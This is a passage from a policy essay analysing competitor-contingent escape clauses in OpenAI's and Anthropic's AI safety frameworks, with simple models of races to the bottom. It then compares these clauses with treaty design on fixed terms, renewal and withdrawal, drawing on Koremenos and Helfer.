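OpenAI can satisfy the last condition with very modest safeguards if the rival has none. The clause sets no end date and doesn't require OpenAI to restore its old requirements once the rival improves. It also covers the most dangerous models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk.

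OpenAI can also get around its four conditions. Before any covered release, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. One factor the committee considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how well those rivals protect them. The four conditions don't apply to this step, so the committee could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival had already raised the baseline, and OpenAI would never need to announce an adjustment. Governments preferred antidumping duties to the GATT escape clause for much the same reason. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, so an attentive reader might notice, but that is much less demanding than meeting the four conditions.

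Other developers' frameworks account for competitors more briefly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework warned that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Such a threshold can loosen without an escape clause, because a model is no longer unique once a competitor has released an equally capable one.

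### Has OpenAI used its clause?

OpenAI has apparently not used the clause in its Preparedness Framework that lets it loosen its commitments when competitors do less. To use the clause properly, OpenAI must acknowledge doing so publicly, and its main statements on the framework in 2026 contain no such acknowledgement. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause was still in effect then.

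The framework's hardest test came in August, when OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run of that type. It doesn't mention competitors' safeguards as a reason to do less. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. The episode is weak evidence about the clause, because OpenAI could have invoked it only if a rival had a similarly capable model and weaker safeguards.

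The clause may not last much longer. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had predicted that it would update the text before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

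### Anthropic reverses the default

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed this arrangement. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did less, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic must strengthen only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.

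The stronger duties are in Appendix A of the policy. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they apply in three scenarios:

- **Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
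- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own models until it can.
- **General upleveling.** If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

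The two scenarios that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The July revision also settled a disputed case by specifying that the threshold has not been crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. There may be good technical reasons for that reading, but it means that changing a definition elsewhere in the policy can postpone the duties in Appendix A.

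The scenarios also omit what may be the most dangerous situation. If Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models and one rival has poor safeguards, Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

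That discretion makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a scenario applies. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Later that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It could have done this under its general discretion, so the pause doesn't establish that Anthropic thought it was in the lead or that its competitors were safe.

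The table compares the four clauses. In the two older Anthropic policies, the clause is attached to the rule for changing the policy, which suggests that the board would have decided whether to invoke it.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | loosens safeguards | loosens safeguards | loosens safeguards | adds stronger duties |
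| Trigger | a clearly bad actor makes global catastrophe imminent | a rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic leads, all relevant rivals are careful, or one has a better safeguard at similar cost |
| Evidence | a "compelling case" | no standard | rigorous confirmation | clear or strong evidence |
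| Who decides | board, after consulting the company's trust | board, after consulting the trust | leadership, advised by an internal committee | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in most cases |
| Disclosure and other price | consult governments, publish the case if possible | admit the overall risk, press for US regulation | announce the change, share information to validate the comparison | regular risk reports, with more detail if rivals' risks are part of the case |
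| Floor | none | none | above the rival's level | existing protections against chemical and biological misuse |
| Duration and return | not stated | not stated | not stated | the leader's duty ends with its lead, the matching duty when it has caught up |

### What happens when nobody knows

Anthropic's old and new policies both call for strong safeguards when every rival is careful and allow weaker ones when some rival isn't. They differ when the evidence about a rival is unclear, which Anthropic expects in many cases.

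Suppose Anthropic has four rivals, and for each one, independently, there is a 50% chance that the evidence shows it to be careful, a 20% chance that the evidence shows it to be careless, and a 30% chance that the evidence is unclear. These figures are invented. Under the old default, assume that Anthropic lowers its safeguards only when it has evidence that at least one rival is careless. The strong safeguards then have a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of staying in place. Under the new default, the duty to match careful rivals arises only if the evidence shows all four to be careful, and the chance of that is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The difference of 35 percentage points consists entirely of cases in which no rival has been shown to be careless but the evidence on at least one is unclear.

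With eight rivals, the figures fall to about 17% and 0.4%. A duty that depends on good evidence about every competitor will rarely apply in a crowded industry unless companies start publishing much more about their safeguards.

### The marginal-risk argument

All of these clauses except the 2023 one draw on the argument that if a rival's model already makes some disaster possible, a similar model from another company adds little danger, so holding it back achieves little. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

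The argument is strongest when the two models are substitutes. A terrorist who can already get a weapon design from one chatbot gains little from access to a second. But the argument is weak for separate dangers. Suppose a rival's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping its developer's control, and a second company's model independently has the same chance. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The second model adds 4.75 percentage points, almost its entire risk, so the rival's recklessness hardly excuses it. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as biological, chemical and cyber risks, although the case for treating models as substitutes is much weaker for self-improvement. The clause also requires that overall risk not meaningfully rise, which should block most such uses if OpenAI applies it honestly.

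Even where models are perfect substitutes, the argument can fail when several companies use it. Suppose five companies offer interchangeable models, and access to any one of them gives attackers a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other four, so each model's marginal risk is zero. All five companies can truthfully report that their models add no risk, even though together they are responsible for the whole 10%.

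The word "unavoidably" matters in Anthropic's definition because a rival's risk is avoidable if the rival would have acted more carefully had others done so. A company that treats that risk as fixed assumes that its own conduct doesn't influence competitors, which is in tension with Anthropic's hope of improving the industry by setting an example.

Anthropic's current policy adds some checks. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

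The most serious check is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must both explicitly approve a risk report when marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the trust. Requiring the trust's approval lets it block the decision, which no outside body can do under OpenAI's clause.

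There are two ways to avoid this veto. The policy doesn't define a major role, so executives who want to proceed have a reason to say the marginal-risk argument played only a minor one. Anthropic could also amend the policy to abolish the veto, which on paper requires the board's approval but only consultation with the trust.

### When clauses refer to one another

A clause that is harmless in one company's framework may have different effects once several companies adopt it. In a hypothetical example, safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and companies A, B and C start at 80, 70 and 60. Each has a clause that lets it drop to 5 points above its weakest rival, a simplified version of OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer.

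If these are the only companies, A and B can drop to 65, and C has to stay at 60 because both rivals are above it. The clauses shrink the more careful companies' lead but don't cause a collapse. If company D joins them with no framework and a score of 30, A, B and C can each drop to 35, a fall of between 25 and 45 points, without breaking their pledges.

If D later improves to 55, the three would have to rise to 60 under a strict reading of the duty to "keep" their safeguards above a rival's. But A and B started above 60, and the clause doesn't require them to return to their original levels.

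Safeguards can collapse when companies misjudge each other. Much of a company's security is secret, so a rival may underestimate it. Suppose only two companies remain, both at 60, and each must stay 5 points ahead of the other but believes the other is 10 points weaker than it is. Each estimates its rival at 50 and drops to 55. In the next round, each estimates its rival at 45 and drops to 50. They would reach zero after twelve rounds, each sincerely believing that it had been the stricter one throughout. More generally, if companies underestimate each other by e points and must stay m points ahead, their safeguards fall by e − m every round whenever e is greater than m. OpenAI's promise to share information that validates its comparison could help by reducing e.

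A fixed floor, a level that doesn't depend on rivals, would stop the slide. With a floor of 50, the two companies stop after two rounds. But a fixed floor leaves a careful company more exposed. Suppose A, B and C will each rewrite their frameworks if they are more than 25 points stricter than their weakest rival.

| Lowest level the clause allows | Weakest rival at 30 | Weakest rival at 0 |
|---|---|---|
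| 5 points above the weakest rival | 35 | 5 |
| Fixed floor of 50 | 50 | 50, but the companies rewrite the pledge |
| 25, or 5 points above the weakest rival if that is higher | 35 | 25 |

Companies never break the relative floor, because it requires so little. The floor of 50 gives the best protection when a rival is moderately careless, but it fails when a rival is completely careless. In this example, 25 is the highest fixed floor that the companies would keep whatever their rivals did. Combining it with the relative floor also keeps them above a moderately careless rival. A real company can't calculate its tolerance this precisely, but it can ask which safeguards it would keep if a competitor had none, and promise those unconditionally.

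Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors do. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on trusted users and security measures. Anthropic was already operating these protections when it made the promise, so it presumably knew it could keep them up. However, it offers no comparable guarantee of safety for its most advanced future models.

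Companies can also use a fixed baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 policy measured a model's help with weapons against what an attacker could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. With that baseline, a rival's release in 2025 could not make Anthropic's next model look harmless, whereas it could if the test were whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack. IAPS also favoured absolute risk thresholds, and wanted a government or industry body to eventually standardise how companies apply them.

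Clauses like Appendix A can also leave every company at the lower standard. Suppose three equally advanced companies each promise a score of 40 unconditionally, and 80 if both of the others reach 80. If all three begin at 80, their pledges give none of them a reason to move. If all three begin at 40, none has to move either, because each is waiting for the others. Under the old default, companies would start at 80 and stay there until one slipped. The new default starts them at 40, and they reach 80 only if at least one raises its score before its pledge requires it. Fudenberg and Koh's racing model has a similar feature at intermediate levels of risk, where both racing and restraint can be self-sustaining.

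Two parts of Appendix A could help move companies from the lower standard to the higher one. A company with a clear lead has to meet the higher standard even if its competitors don't, and the upleveling promise spreads cheap improvements among companies. Neither would do much to get an expensive safeguard adopted when no company has a clear lead.

### A race to the bottom, or just candour?

Critics took OpenAI's clause to mean that competition would determine its safety standards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, discussing the framework as a whole, worried that companies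 would downgrade risks just as their models approached them.

The arithmetic above supports part of this criticism, since relative floors do let one careless developer lower the standards of several careful ones. The conditions in OpenAI's clause would limit that drop if the company applied them strictly, but the more serious problem is that OpenAI decides whether it has met them. It confirms the trigger, estimates the effect on overall risk and compares its own safeguards with a competitor's. Bagwell and Staiger's work on tariffs suggests what to expect when a party can declare an emergency on evidence that others can't check.

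Vague standards make it easier for a company to be its own judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, complained that OpenAI's standard for High models was too vague to show what level of assurance would suffice. If outsiders can't tell what OpenAI's full safeguards are, they can hardly tell when it has lowered them. Anthropic's reports are more detailed, but Williams and Freund still describe the company as "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, assesses its progress and chooses most of the redactions. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust asks for it.

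The argument for these clauses is that a company under enough pressure will loosen its safeguards anyway, so it should say so in advance. Williams and Freund consider three options Anthropic had when it came to doubt its pause commitment: keep the promise and fall behind, keep the promise and rely on the footnote, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. Relying on the footnote, they argue, would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

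The argument against putting the escape clause in a footnote is persuasive. Many people had read Anthropic's commitment as binding, although the clause made all of it conditional, and some felt misled when the company changed course. A condition in a prominent appendix is less likely to cause that misunderstanding. But under the new policy, Anthropic still gains from finding that a model's marginal risk is small, because it can use that finding to justify the model when industry-wide risk is high. It now has to publish more of its reasoning and, in major cases, persuade the trust.

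The argument from honesty also depends on how likely the company was to keep the stricter promise. If the company would certainly have broken it, replacing it with an accurate one loses nothing and gives the public useful information. If there was a fair chance that embarrassment would have made the company hold back a dangerous model, replacing the promise gives up that chance. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused, which is partly why the change worried them less than it worried others.

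OpenAI could have been just as frank about competition and still written a stricter clause. It could have named a fixed minimum, asked an outside evaluator to confirm the trigger, and promised to restore its full safeguards within ninety days of the rival fixing its own.

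## Time limits, expiry and renewal

The competitor clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks leave the company to judge when circumstances have changed enough to loosen a safeguard, whereas a sunset clause with a fixed date requires no such judgement. States use time limits far more than escape clauses. In Koremenos's treaty sample, the share of agreements with a fixed term ranges from just over half of environmental agreements to more than 80% of economic ones. AI companies have mostly avoided time limits. The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date.

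### A fixed term as insurance

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treats a fixed term as a kind of insurance. After governments reach an agreement, prices may move, technologies may change or one party may grow stronger. If the agreement ends after five years, a state risks only five years on bad terms. In return for this protection, it accepts the burden of negotiating again. Koremenos therefore predicts that states will choose fixed terms more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiation is more burdensome.

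A simplified calculation, which is not Koremenos's own model, shows how the same three factors could determine the length of the term. Suppose a party's gains from an agreement drift at random, so that t years after signing their variance is σ²t. A party with risk aversion r would give up about ½rσ²t a year to be rid of that risk, which averages rσ²T/4 over a term of T years. If each renegotiation costs c, the total cost per year is

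c/T + rσ²T/4

and the cheapest term is T = 2√(c/rσ²). With c = 4 and both r and σ² equal to 1, that is four years. If uncertainty (σ²) quadruples, the best term falls to two years. If renegotiation becomes four times as expensive, it rises to eight.

For a company that can rewrite its own framework, c is close to zero, and so is the best term. The company can change the framework whenever it likes, so it doesn't need an expiry date to protect it from a bad bargain. The insurance argument applies to pledges that a company can't change alone, such as those between several developers. In a company's own framework, an end date is useful only for making the company decide in public, at a time it didn't pick for convenience, whether it still stands by its promises.

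Koremenos tested the predictions on a random sample of agreements and found strong support for them. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes the coding of the larger sample of 234 agreements. Coders rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained from an agreement, or if nobody could be sure how it would work in practice. Other coders recorded the agreement's terms, so that neither group's judgements could influence the other's. About 60% of the agreements met the test for high uncertainty, and an AI safety pledge surely would too.

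These results show that states choose fixed terms where the theory predicts they will, but not that the resulting agreements survive better. Koremenos relies largely on cases for that claim. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. No permanent division would have satisfied both sides, but each could accept a division that lasted a few years. Members altered the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over the period. Koremenos concludes that such agreements should be judged as a series, and that a demanding short agreement can be a deeper commitment than a vague permanent one.

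Koremenos also counts the end of the coffee cartel as a success, because Latin American economies had diversified and the United States, which had joined for Cold War reasons, had won the Cold War. But the quota system collapsed in July 1989, some months before the Berlin Wall fell. Coffee growers also had grounds to disagree, because prices dropped by about half that year.

Besides uncertainty, existing agreements between the parties can influence duration. In *Design in Context* (2014), Mark Copelovitch and Tonya Putnam reanalysed Koremenos's data with this variable added. They found that parties with existing agreements were more likely to set a time limit, and less likely to include an exit clause or outside dispute settlement. Perhaps partners with a record of cooperation expect to renew, so an end date worries them less. AI companies also make commitments alongside existing ones. Anthropic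 reports considerable overlap between the voluntary frameworks it has joined, so if one lapsed, much of its content would survive in the others.

### What renewal costs

Rosendorff and Milner think that sunset clauses and planned renegotiation have greater drawbacks than escape clauses, and that states therefore use them less. Expiry reopens the whole agreement, and the new talks may fail. Their claim about use doesn't fit Koremenos's sample, in which fixed terms are much more common than escape clauses. They could still be right about the drawbacks, since states may accept serious ones to get something they need.

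In Koremenos's earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, noise is another problem. If outcomes vary a lot by chance, the parties learn little from a few years of experience about whether the terms were fair, so renegotiating is less worthwhile. The problem is worse when disasters are rare. Everyone would expect a year in which no model causes a catastrophe, whether the safeguards were essential or useless, so companies could reach a renewal date with hardly any more evidence than they had when they signed.

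A fixed term does, however, shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, though some of that gap may exist because short agreements deal with easier subjects. The paper describes a trade-off between reaching an agreement quickly and reaching one that may last longer. Companies that release new models every few months have good reason to prefer the quick agreement.

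### Amazon sets a date, Microsoft waits for a law

A pledge can expire on a set date, expire once a law or policy is in place, or have no expiry and only a scheduled review. Amazon and Microsoft used the first two designs in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, and hoped that Congress would use the year to pass rules. A day later, Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it.

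Congress passed no such law, so Microsoft's promise stayed in force without a new decision. Amazon's deadline forced it to decide whether to continue its halt, and in May 2021, a few weeks before the year was up, it extended the halt until further notice. This left Amazon with a weaker commitment than Microsoft's, because the halt no longer had an end date and didn't depend on a law either.

Because the halt has no new deadline, Amazon has had no set date for explaining what it covers. Amazon's service terms apply the halt to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024, a Justice Department inventory listed an early-stage FBI project that would use Rekognition to find things such as weapons in images and video. The project may well have been within the terms, but many people had understood the 2020 announcement to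 cover more.

Amazon's halt was also an easy test of a time limit. It cost the company little because police work was a tiny part of its business and IBM had given up general-purpose facial recognition days before, although specialist vendors such as Clearview AI kept selling. An AI company that delayed its main product for a year would face much more pressure to resume when the deadline arrived.

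### The White House commitments and the law that may have arrived

The 2023 White House commitments follow Microsoft's design and end once regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprinted, does not specify whose regulations count, how much overlap is enough, or who announces that the commitments have ended.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early candidate for the awaited regulation. It required companies building the most powerful models to share details about them with the government before release, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A company that regarded the order as the awaited regulation could have considered its pledge finished. Nothing in the pledge's text would have revived it after the revocation, so the company would have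 had neither obligation. A snapback, a term that automatically restores an obligation when a stated event occurs, would have reinstated the pledge when the order was revoked.

Two newer sets of rules might also have ended the commitments. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 in January 2026. Both overlap with the commitments on testing, security and reporting, but neither covers all eight commitments. Expiry may also differ between signatories. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the companies that joined that September, applied its model-specific duties to any model more powerful than the company's own best, rather than the industry's best. It could therefore cover a small developer that California's law exempts, so the pledge might have expired for OpenAI but still apply to Stability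 AI.

No one has announced that the pledge has expired for any company, and the companies' conduct doesn't settle whether it has. In March 2025 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the commitments were gone from Anthropic's website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed them. Because the pledge ends on a condition rather than a fixed date, outsiders had to ask whether the deletion was a breach. Anthropic later published a separate framework for complying with Senate Bill 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary commitment, so it evidently doesn't think that a law on the same subject automatically ends a company's own promises.

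Tying expiry to a law also gives companies some influence over when their commitments end, because they lobby on the law. If the expected law is stricter than the pledge, a signatory has an incentive to oppose the law to keep the pledge in force. When FedScoop asked IBM about the commitments after the 2024 election, IBM said it would keep advocating policies without burdens such as mandatory third-party audits. IBM would probably have taken that position with or without the pledge. But a weak pledge with no fixed end date can substitute for years for the regulation it was supposed to precede.

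### A pause that ended because people wanted it to

The end of the US funding pause on gain-of-function research also depended on an event, and the pause did lead to a decision. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger abilities, and the worrying ones could make a virus deadlier or more contagious. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research.

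A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments before funding them. The pause had lasted three years and two months.

The funding pause had no deadline either, but the government that had imposed it could also bring about the event that would end it, and the wait hurt people with access to that government. Virologists had lost funding, and NIH wanted to resume supporting their work. By contrast, hardly anyone was losing money while the White House commitments remained in effect pending a law. An event-based expiry seems to force a decision only when someone who can cause the event finds the wait burdensome.

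The pause also had an escape clause. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and within months NIH had let several projects on MERS and influenza resume. These exemptions probably made a three-year pause easier to sustain, but each one left fewer researchers with a reason to demand a quick decision.

A decision, once reached, may not be strict. Only a handful of projects went to the department for review in the new procedure's first years, and critics argued that its definitions exempted too much research.

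### New START runs out of extensions

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years, and the two countries could extend it by up to five more. In 2020 the Trump administration sought broader terms in return for a shorter extension, first a treaty that included China and later a freeze on all warheads. The talks failed. President Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and the two governments quickly agreed to extend it unchanged for the full five years.

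New START's 2021 deadline forced a decision, but the parties chose to postpone the hard questions. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension, and said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after expiry if the United States did the same. The treaty allowed no further extension, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

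Koremenos would judge the series of treaties rather than a single one, and this series had resumed after a lapse before. START I expired in December 2009, fourteen months before its successor, New START, took effect. But in 2009 the two governments were already close to a new treaty and promised to carry on in the spirit of the old one. The two treaties' expiry dates were equally firm. The parties' desire for another agreement had changed, and an end date can't create that desire.

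### Reviews that nothing depends on

Scheduling reviews without an expiry date avoids the risk of accidental collapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has used both an expiry date and reviews alone. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which members had to decide how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. States without nuclear weapons had some leverage while the decision was open, and the package they accepted included stronger five-yearly reviews and a promise to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test-ban text on time, although that treaty has never entered into force. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force because it was permanent, but this also meant that no member had to make concessions to prevent those failures.

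California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. A company can complete the review without changing anything. That is fine if the framework is strong, but the review puts no more pressure on a company with a weak one than the failed Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences put on nuclear states. Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, go somewhat further because they include a decision about whether to continue developing and deploying its models, although the default is still to continue.

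### A date for rivals to wait for

Fast technical change is a reason to give a pledge among competing AI companies a short term. A danger threshold set two years ago may describe a capability that every developer has since passed. But a company that knows when the pledge ends can prepare a forbidden model in the meantime and release it as soon as the pledge expires, and its rivals know this.

A time-limited pledge can fail from the start if everyone is sure that the companies won't renew it. Each company gains by breaking the pledge in the final period, because there is no later cooperation left to lose. Since cooperation will then break down anyway, the threat to end it doesn't deter anyone in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. A real chance of renewal prevents this by giving companies future cooperation to lose.

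The two companies in the earlier worked example can show how large the chance must be. Each earns 3 per period while both keep the pledge and 1 once they race, gains an extra 2 by breaking it in an ordinary period, and has a δ of 0.8. Leave shocks aside, and suppose that the pledge runs for T periods and that the companies then renew it with probability q. The temptation is greatest in the last period of a term, when a company will keep the pledge only if

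δqV ≥ 2, where V = 2(1 − δᵀ) / [(1 − δ)(1 − qδᵀ)]

V is how much more a company earns from the start of a new term onwards than it would by racing. The chance of renewal must be at least 33% with a term of five periods, 48% with two and 63% with one. Companies therefore need more confidence in renewal when terms are shorter, and the uncertainty that makes them want a short term is likely to reduce that confidence.

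Whether a fixed term suits a pledge also depends on what the pledge is meant to achieve. A temporary ban on publishing a model's weights only delays publication, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The delay is useful if somebody uses it, as the US government used the gain-of-function pause to write a policy. Renewable terms better suit a limit on how a company runs a model on its own servers, because the company can still tighten its safeguards at the next renewal.

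Companies could also decide on renewal well before a pledge expires. They might sign for two years and vote every six months on adding another six. A company that refused to extend would then have eighteen months left under the pledge. The calculation above implies that cooperation would start to break down on the day of the refusal, since everyone would know which period was the last. In practice, rivals and governments would have those eighteen months to negotiate or legislate, compared with the sixteen days Biden had to extend New START.

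## Withdrawal clauses, notice periods and stated reasons

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave a pledge while the others stay, whereas an expiry date ends the pledge for everyone at once. When one party withdraws, the others have to decide whether to carry on without it. The terms of the clause determine how long they have to decide and what the departing party still owes them.

Some treaties bar states from leaving during an initial period, which is three years under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Many also require notice, a wait between announcing an exit and being free of the obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year, while a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time. A minority of clauses, mostly in arms control, require the departing state to give its reasons. Some duties can continue after the exit.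 The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, continues to cover existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Treaties may also set terms for return. A state can rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days after filing its papers.

*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) compares withdrawal clauses by calculating an "effective commitment period", the number of years a treaty stays in force for a state that tries to leave the day after ratifying it. By that measure, the Paris Agreement commits a new member for four years, a three-year minimum stay followed by one year's notice.

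### Why an agreement would let anyone leave

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) compares a withdrawal clause to insurance, and Koremenos makes a similar comparison for fixed terms. The clause makes joining less risky, so more governments will join, and each may accept more demanding obligations. A withdrawal clause protects a party more than a fixed term does because the party can leave before any end date, usually without having to give a reason.

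Governments seldom use this right. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Only 3.5% of the treaties concluded since 1945 had lost a member. But these figures exclude threats to leave, which can achieve more than leaving. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed for a passenger's death at about $8,300. Airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 on flights to and from the United States, and the government withdrew its notice just before it took effect.

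A notice period makes this kind of bargaining possible because a party can announce its departure, wait for an offer and still change its mind. Helfer uses this to explain why a government would leave openly when it could cheat in secret. Secret cheating suits a party that wants the others to keep to the existing terms, but a party that wants different terms has to make its dissatisfaction public. This may be part of why AI companies rarely announce a withdrawal, since their current pledges give them no better terms to bargain for.

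Threats to withdraw work best when they come from a party the others need. In a pact among AI developers, the company with the most capable model could demand looser safeguards in return for staying, while a small developer's threat would not worry the others. Helfer argues that such a threat does less damage to a party's reputation if circumstances have really changed than if the party just wants a larger share of the original bargain. A duty to state reasons helps the others judge which is the case.

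How freely an agreement can let members leave depends on who benefits from it. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses its low tariffs abroad, so few members want to leave even when they are free to. A state that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from what the remaining members do. AI safety pledges are more like the climate treaty. A company that left a shared pause commitment would still be safer because of its rivals' restraint, and would face less competition. Such a pledge therefore needs stricter exit terms or a benefit that only members receive, such as shared reports of attacks on their models.

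In an experiment that Helfer describes, John Orbell and colleagues let players of a prisoner's dilemma leave the game for a fixed payment. More defectors than cooperators left, although the experimenters had predicted that cooperators would leave, since they earn less. If AI companies behaved the same way, a withdrawal clause would remove some of the members most likely to cheat. However, the experimenters thought that cooperators stayed because they cared about the group, and companies that answer to investors may care less.

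### Treaties with no withdrawal clause

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that leaves under either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

Lawyers still disagree about which treaties imply a right to withdraw. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft of the rule, proposed a list that would let states leave treaties on trade, alliances or technical cooperation, but not treaties of peace or disarmament. The drafters disagreed over the proposal and settled on vaguer wording. An AI safety treaty without a withdrawal clause could count as technical cooperation or as disarmament, so its members might learn only during a dispute whether they could leave.

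A ban on leaving doesn't always keep states in. The Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although its constitution had no withdrawal clause. When they returned years later, they accepted the organisation's view that they had merely stopped participating temporarily, and paid part of the dues they had missed. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the main treaty on civil and political rights. A United Nations committee concluded that no state could leave it, while the Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Helfer takes the earlier cases as a sign that forbidding withdrawal may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

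### Do states prefer longer notice?

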